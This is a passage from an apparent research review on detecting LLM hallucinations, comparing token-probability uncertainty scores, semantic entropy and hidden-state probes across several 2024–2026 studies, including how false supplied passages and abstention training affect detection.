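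In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) varied the supplied text while keeping each question the same. They took 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions, and had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite the supporting passages to include plausible falsehoods. Three open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters answered each question 15 times without a passage, 15 times with the correct passage and 15 times with the false one.

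Their uncertainty measure uses the $K$ highest logits at each token, $a_1, \dots, a_K$:

$$\text{EU} = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a_k+1)}.$$

Higher logits mean lower uncertainty. For each response, they averaged the measure over the tokens where it was lowest.

The important cases are questions that a model answered correctly more than 60% of the time without a passage but less than 40% of the time with a false one. A good uncertainty score would rise on these questions, but uncertainty stayed low and its distribution narrowed, most strongly for Gemma 3 12B. The average shift was modest for Fanar 9B. Correct passages also lowered uncertainty on questions that the models had got wrong, so the measure fell whether the passage was true or false.

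These results may not hold for token probabilities, because adding the same constant to every logit lowers this measure but leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the paper's own example, though, both indicate greater confidence after the model reads a false passage. Asked who the US president is, Qwen2.5-7B gave "Joe" a logit of 30.6 and the second-ranked token 25.9. After a passage claiming that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, the top logit was 45.3, for the start of "Oliver", and the second was 32.0. Counting only the tokens listed in the example, the top token's probability rises from about 98% to almost 100%.

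Low uncertainty is reasonable in one sense, because the model has accurately repeated what the passage says. The answer is false but not an intrinsic hallucination, since the passage supports it. Someone would have to fact-check the passage itself to catch the error.

### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, tried to exclude missing knowledge as a cause. Their procedure had three steps:

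1. They asked each question six times, after three solved examples, and kept only the questions that the model answered correctly every time.
2. They asked again with a different introduction and one solved example. One introduction imitated a child asking for help with a school project. The other described two students who only needed to pass a test, and included deliberate typos.
3. They collected the wrong answers and measured certainty by the first answer token's probability, its lead over the runner-up, and semantic entropy.

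The threshold for "certain" was chosen to minimise the combined number of certain errors and uncertain correct answers, using equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Between 10% and 40% of the errors still counted as certain. Models trained to follow instructions were more confident in their errors than base models. With the child's introduction, about 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors had at least 0.9. Gemma 2 27B was about as certain of its errors as the 9B version.

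A follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), used more natural prompts. Llama 3.1 8B normally gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox after an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate". With a set of realistic prompts, the three base models got wrong 4% to 11% of the questions they had answered correctly all six times. Across base and instruction-tuned models, 9% to 43% of such errors were confident. Multiplying the ends of these ranges suggests that confident errors affect very roughly 0.3% to 5% of the questions a model can answer.

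To check that the models had the knowledge, Simhi and colleagues shifted the models' hidden states in a direction associated with correct answers. This fixed 13% to 21% of the errors on questions the models could answer, compared with 5% to 7% on questions they had never answered correctly. The number of solved examples differed between the knowledge check and the test, so the new wording may not have caused every error.

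Any imperfect score leaves some errors above its threshold, so the share of confident errors alone doesn't show that they are a distinct kind. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* therefore tests whether the same confident errors appear with both introductions. For the instruction-tuned Mistral on trivia questions, 36% of the confident errors found with either introduction appeared with both, compared with 8% for random sets of errors of the same size. Confident errors are therefore repeatable, but this doesn't prove that they have a separate cause, because a wrong answer with a high probability should recur more often when the wording changes than one with a low probability.

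### Errors that survive rephrasing

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, sort wrong answers by asking the question again with 30 paraphrases, several instructions and five decoding settings. If any version produces the correct answer, the original error is a "semantic illusion". If none does, the error is a "confabulation", unless the model expresses doubt at least once, in which case it counts as expressed uncertainty and not as a hallucination. These are not necessarily the same errors as the "confabulations" that Farquhar and colleagues studied, which tend to vary between samples.

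The test used trivia and other factual questions with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The researchers labelled the errors twice, the second time adding an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know". For each type of error, the table shows its share of all errors and the average share that seven uncertainty-based detectors missed.

| Type of error | Share, no invitation | Missed | Share, with invitation | Missed |
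|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 35.6% | 64% | 35.9% |
| Confabulation | 36% | 34.2% | 4% | 50.4% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 22.9% | 32% | 30.8% |

Without the invitation, the detectors missed confabulations and semantic illusions about equally often. With it, most of the errors first labelled as confabulations moved into the uncertainty group, and the detectors missed half of the remaining confabulations. The gap between this rate and the one for semantic illusions is uncertain, because the confabulation rate had a standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points across only seven methods. The two types of error differed much more clearly in how often the methods corrected them. Without the invitation, the methods corrected 29.5% of semantic illusions but only 3.9% of confabulations.

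Kim and colleagues label an answer confident if it contains no expression of doubt, so a confabulation can still have a low token probability. A semantic illusion needs only one correct answer among all the versions of the question. For the median semantic illusion, only 17% of paraphrases produced the right answer with Gemma and 13% with Llama. Simhi and colleagues required six correct answers out of six, which is much better evidence that the model has the knowledge.

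### What probes add

Probes on hidden states might detect errors that the output probabilities miss. Zhou and colleagues tested this on three datasets, this time without supplied passages. The table shows the AUROC of the best untrained score (mean log-probability, P(True) or a logit-based measure) and of the best of four probes.

| Model | TruthfulQA, untrained / probe | TriviaQA, untrained / probe | Mathematics, untrained / probe |
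|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar 9B | 0.597 / 0.734 | 0.774 / 0.783 | 0.757 / 0.833 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.642 / 0.794 | 0.774 / 0.812 | 0.664 / 0.703 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.790 / 0.733 | 0.806 / 0.818 | 0.791 / 0.834 |

The best probe won eight of the nine comparisons, but its lead on TriviaQA was at most 0.04. Zhou and colleagues conclude that combining hidden states from several tokens, especially high-uncertainty ones, improves detection. But the strongest combination they highlight on TriviaQA averaged the five tokens with the lowest uncertainty and added the final token. They also didn't test the probes on errors caused by false passages, so the study doesn't show that probes can detect such errors.

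In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024), the most useful hidden states were at the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about Connecticut's capital. On TriviaQA with an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B, a probe on those states had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.71 at the last generated token. The minimum logit also improved, from 0.63 to 0.75, when the researchers used only the answer tokens, so part of the gain comes from choosing the right tokens.

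Training on labelled answers may account for another part of the probes' advantage. Moslonka and colleagues improved on plain entropy just by fitting weights to the top log-probabilities. To show that output probabilities leave out useful information, a study should compare a probe with a classifier trained on those probabilities using the same labels.

The direct evidence on confident errors is encouraging but limited. The probe by Cheang and colleagues raised AUROC on Llama's associated errors from 0.49 to 0.69, which is still poor. In *HACK*, probes performed only slightly worse on confident errors than on errors overall. Certainty-based methods performed much worse, as expected, because certainty scores defined which errors counted as confident.

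### How well probes transfer

A probe is useful in practice only if it works on questions unlike its training examples. In *HACK*, probes trained with one style of prompt lost less than 5 percentage points of accuracy when tested with another. But the model and the source of the questions stayed the same, so this was an easy test. Orgad and colleagues found that probes transferred between tasks that needed similar skills, such as recalling facts, but did no better than scores based on logits when the tasks needed different skills.

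A probe's ranking can reverse on data unlike its training data. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports AUROCs above 0.95 for probes on Llama 3.3 70B when the training and test data were of the same kind. A probe trained on one unusual form of lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary kinds of true and false statements, so it usually ranked them the wrong way round. Training on all the kinds of data together worked well on every one. This suggests using varied training data, but a probe could still fail on a kind of error that the data leaves out.

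A probe can also need a new threshold on new data even when it still ranks outputs well. *Grounding Probes* (2026) runs generated text through a separate model and applies probes to that model's hidden states. The probes had AUROCs of 0.837 to 0.943 on question answering from another benchmark, but did worse on dialogue and summarisation. The default threshold was less suitable for the new data, so a developer would need labelled examples from the intended task to reset it.

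Training on mixed data works, which shows that some failures to transfer come from how the probe was trained rather than from the lack of information that Yona and colleagues suspect.

### What abstention leaves behind

Kim and colleagues argue that as models learn to say "I don't know", the remaining errors will mostly be confident ones, which are the hardest to detect from the output. Ranking should become harder if the model abstains on the answers the score rates as doubtful. If abstention depends on something else, such as the topic of the question, AUROC need not fall.

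Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse 1,000 prompts that had produced unassociated errors and to keep its correct answers to 1,000 others. On new prompts, it refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors, 28% of those that had led to associated errors, and 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly.

Applying these rates to the original 12,293 answers gives a rough estimate of the effect on ranking. Errors would fall from 8,787 to about 2,340, but the associated share would rise from 16% to 43%. The AUROC for a mixture of errors is the average of the AUROCs for each kind, weighted by how common it is. For token probability, it would therefore fall from

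$$0.16 \times 0.49 + 0.84 \times 0.86 \approx 0.80$$

to

$$0.43 \times 0.49 + 0.57 \times 0.86 \approx 0.70.$$

This assumes the AUROC for each kind of error stays the same. The true fall could be larger, because refusals probably remove the least confident errors of each kind first. Users would see far fewer errors, but token probability would be worse at finding those that remained.

The figures from Kim and colleagues suggest a smaller effect. If expressed uncertainty doesn't count as hallucination, the detectors missed about 35% of hallucinations without the invitation to say "I don't know" and about 37% with it. They missed half of the confabulations, but this hardly affects the total because semantic illusions were 16 times as common. The test is also indirect, because the invitation changed the labels but the detectors still received the original prompts.

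Yona and colleagues call the confident errors that remain after a model expresses its doubts "honest mistakes", which only more knowledge can fix. That description fits errors about facts the model never learned, but not the Greenland example, where the model could already answer correctly but gave a wrong answer when the prompt changed.
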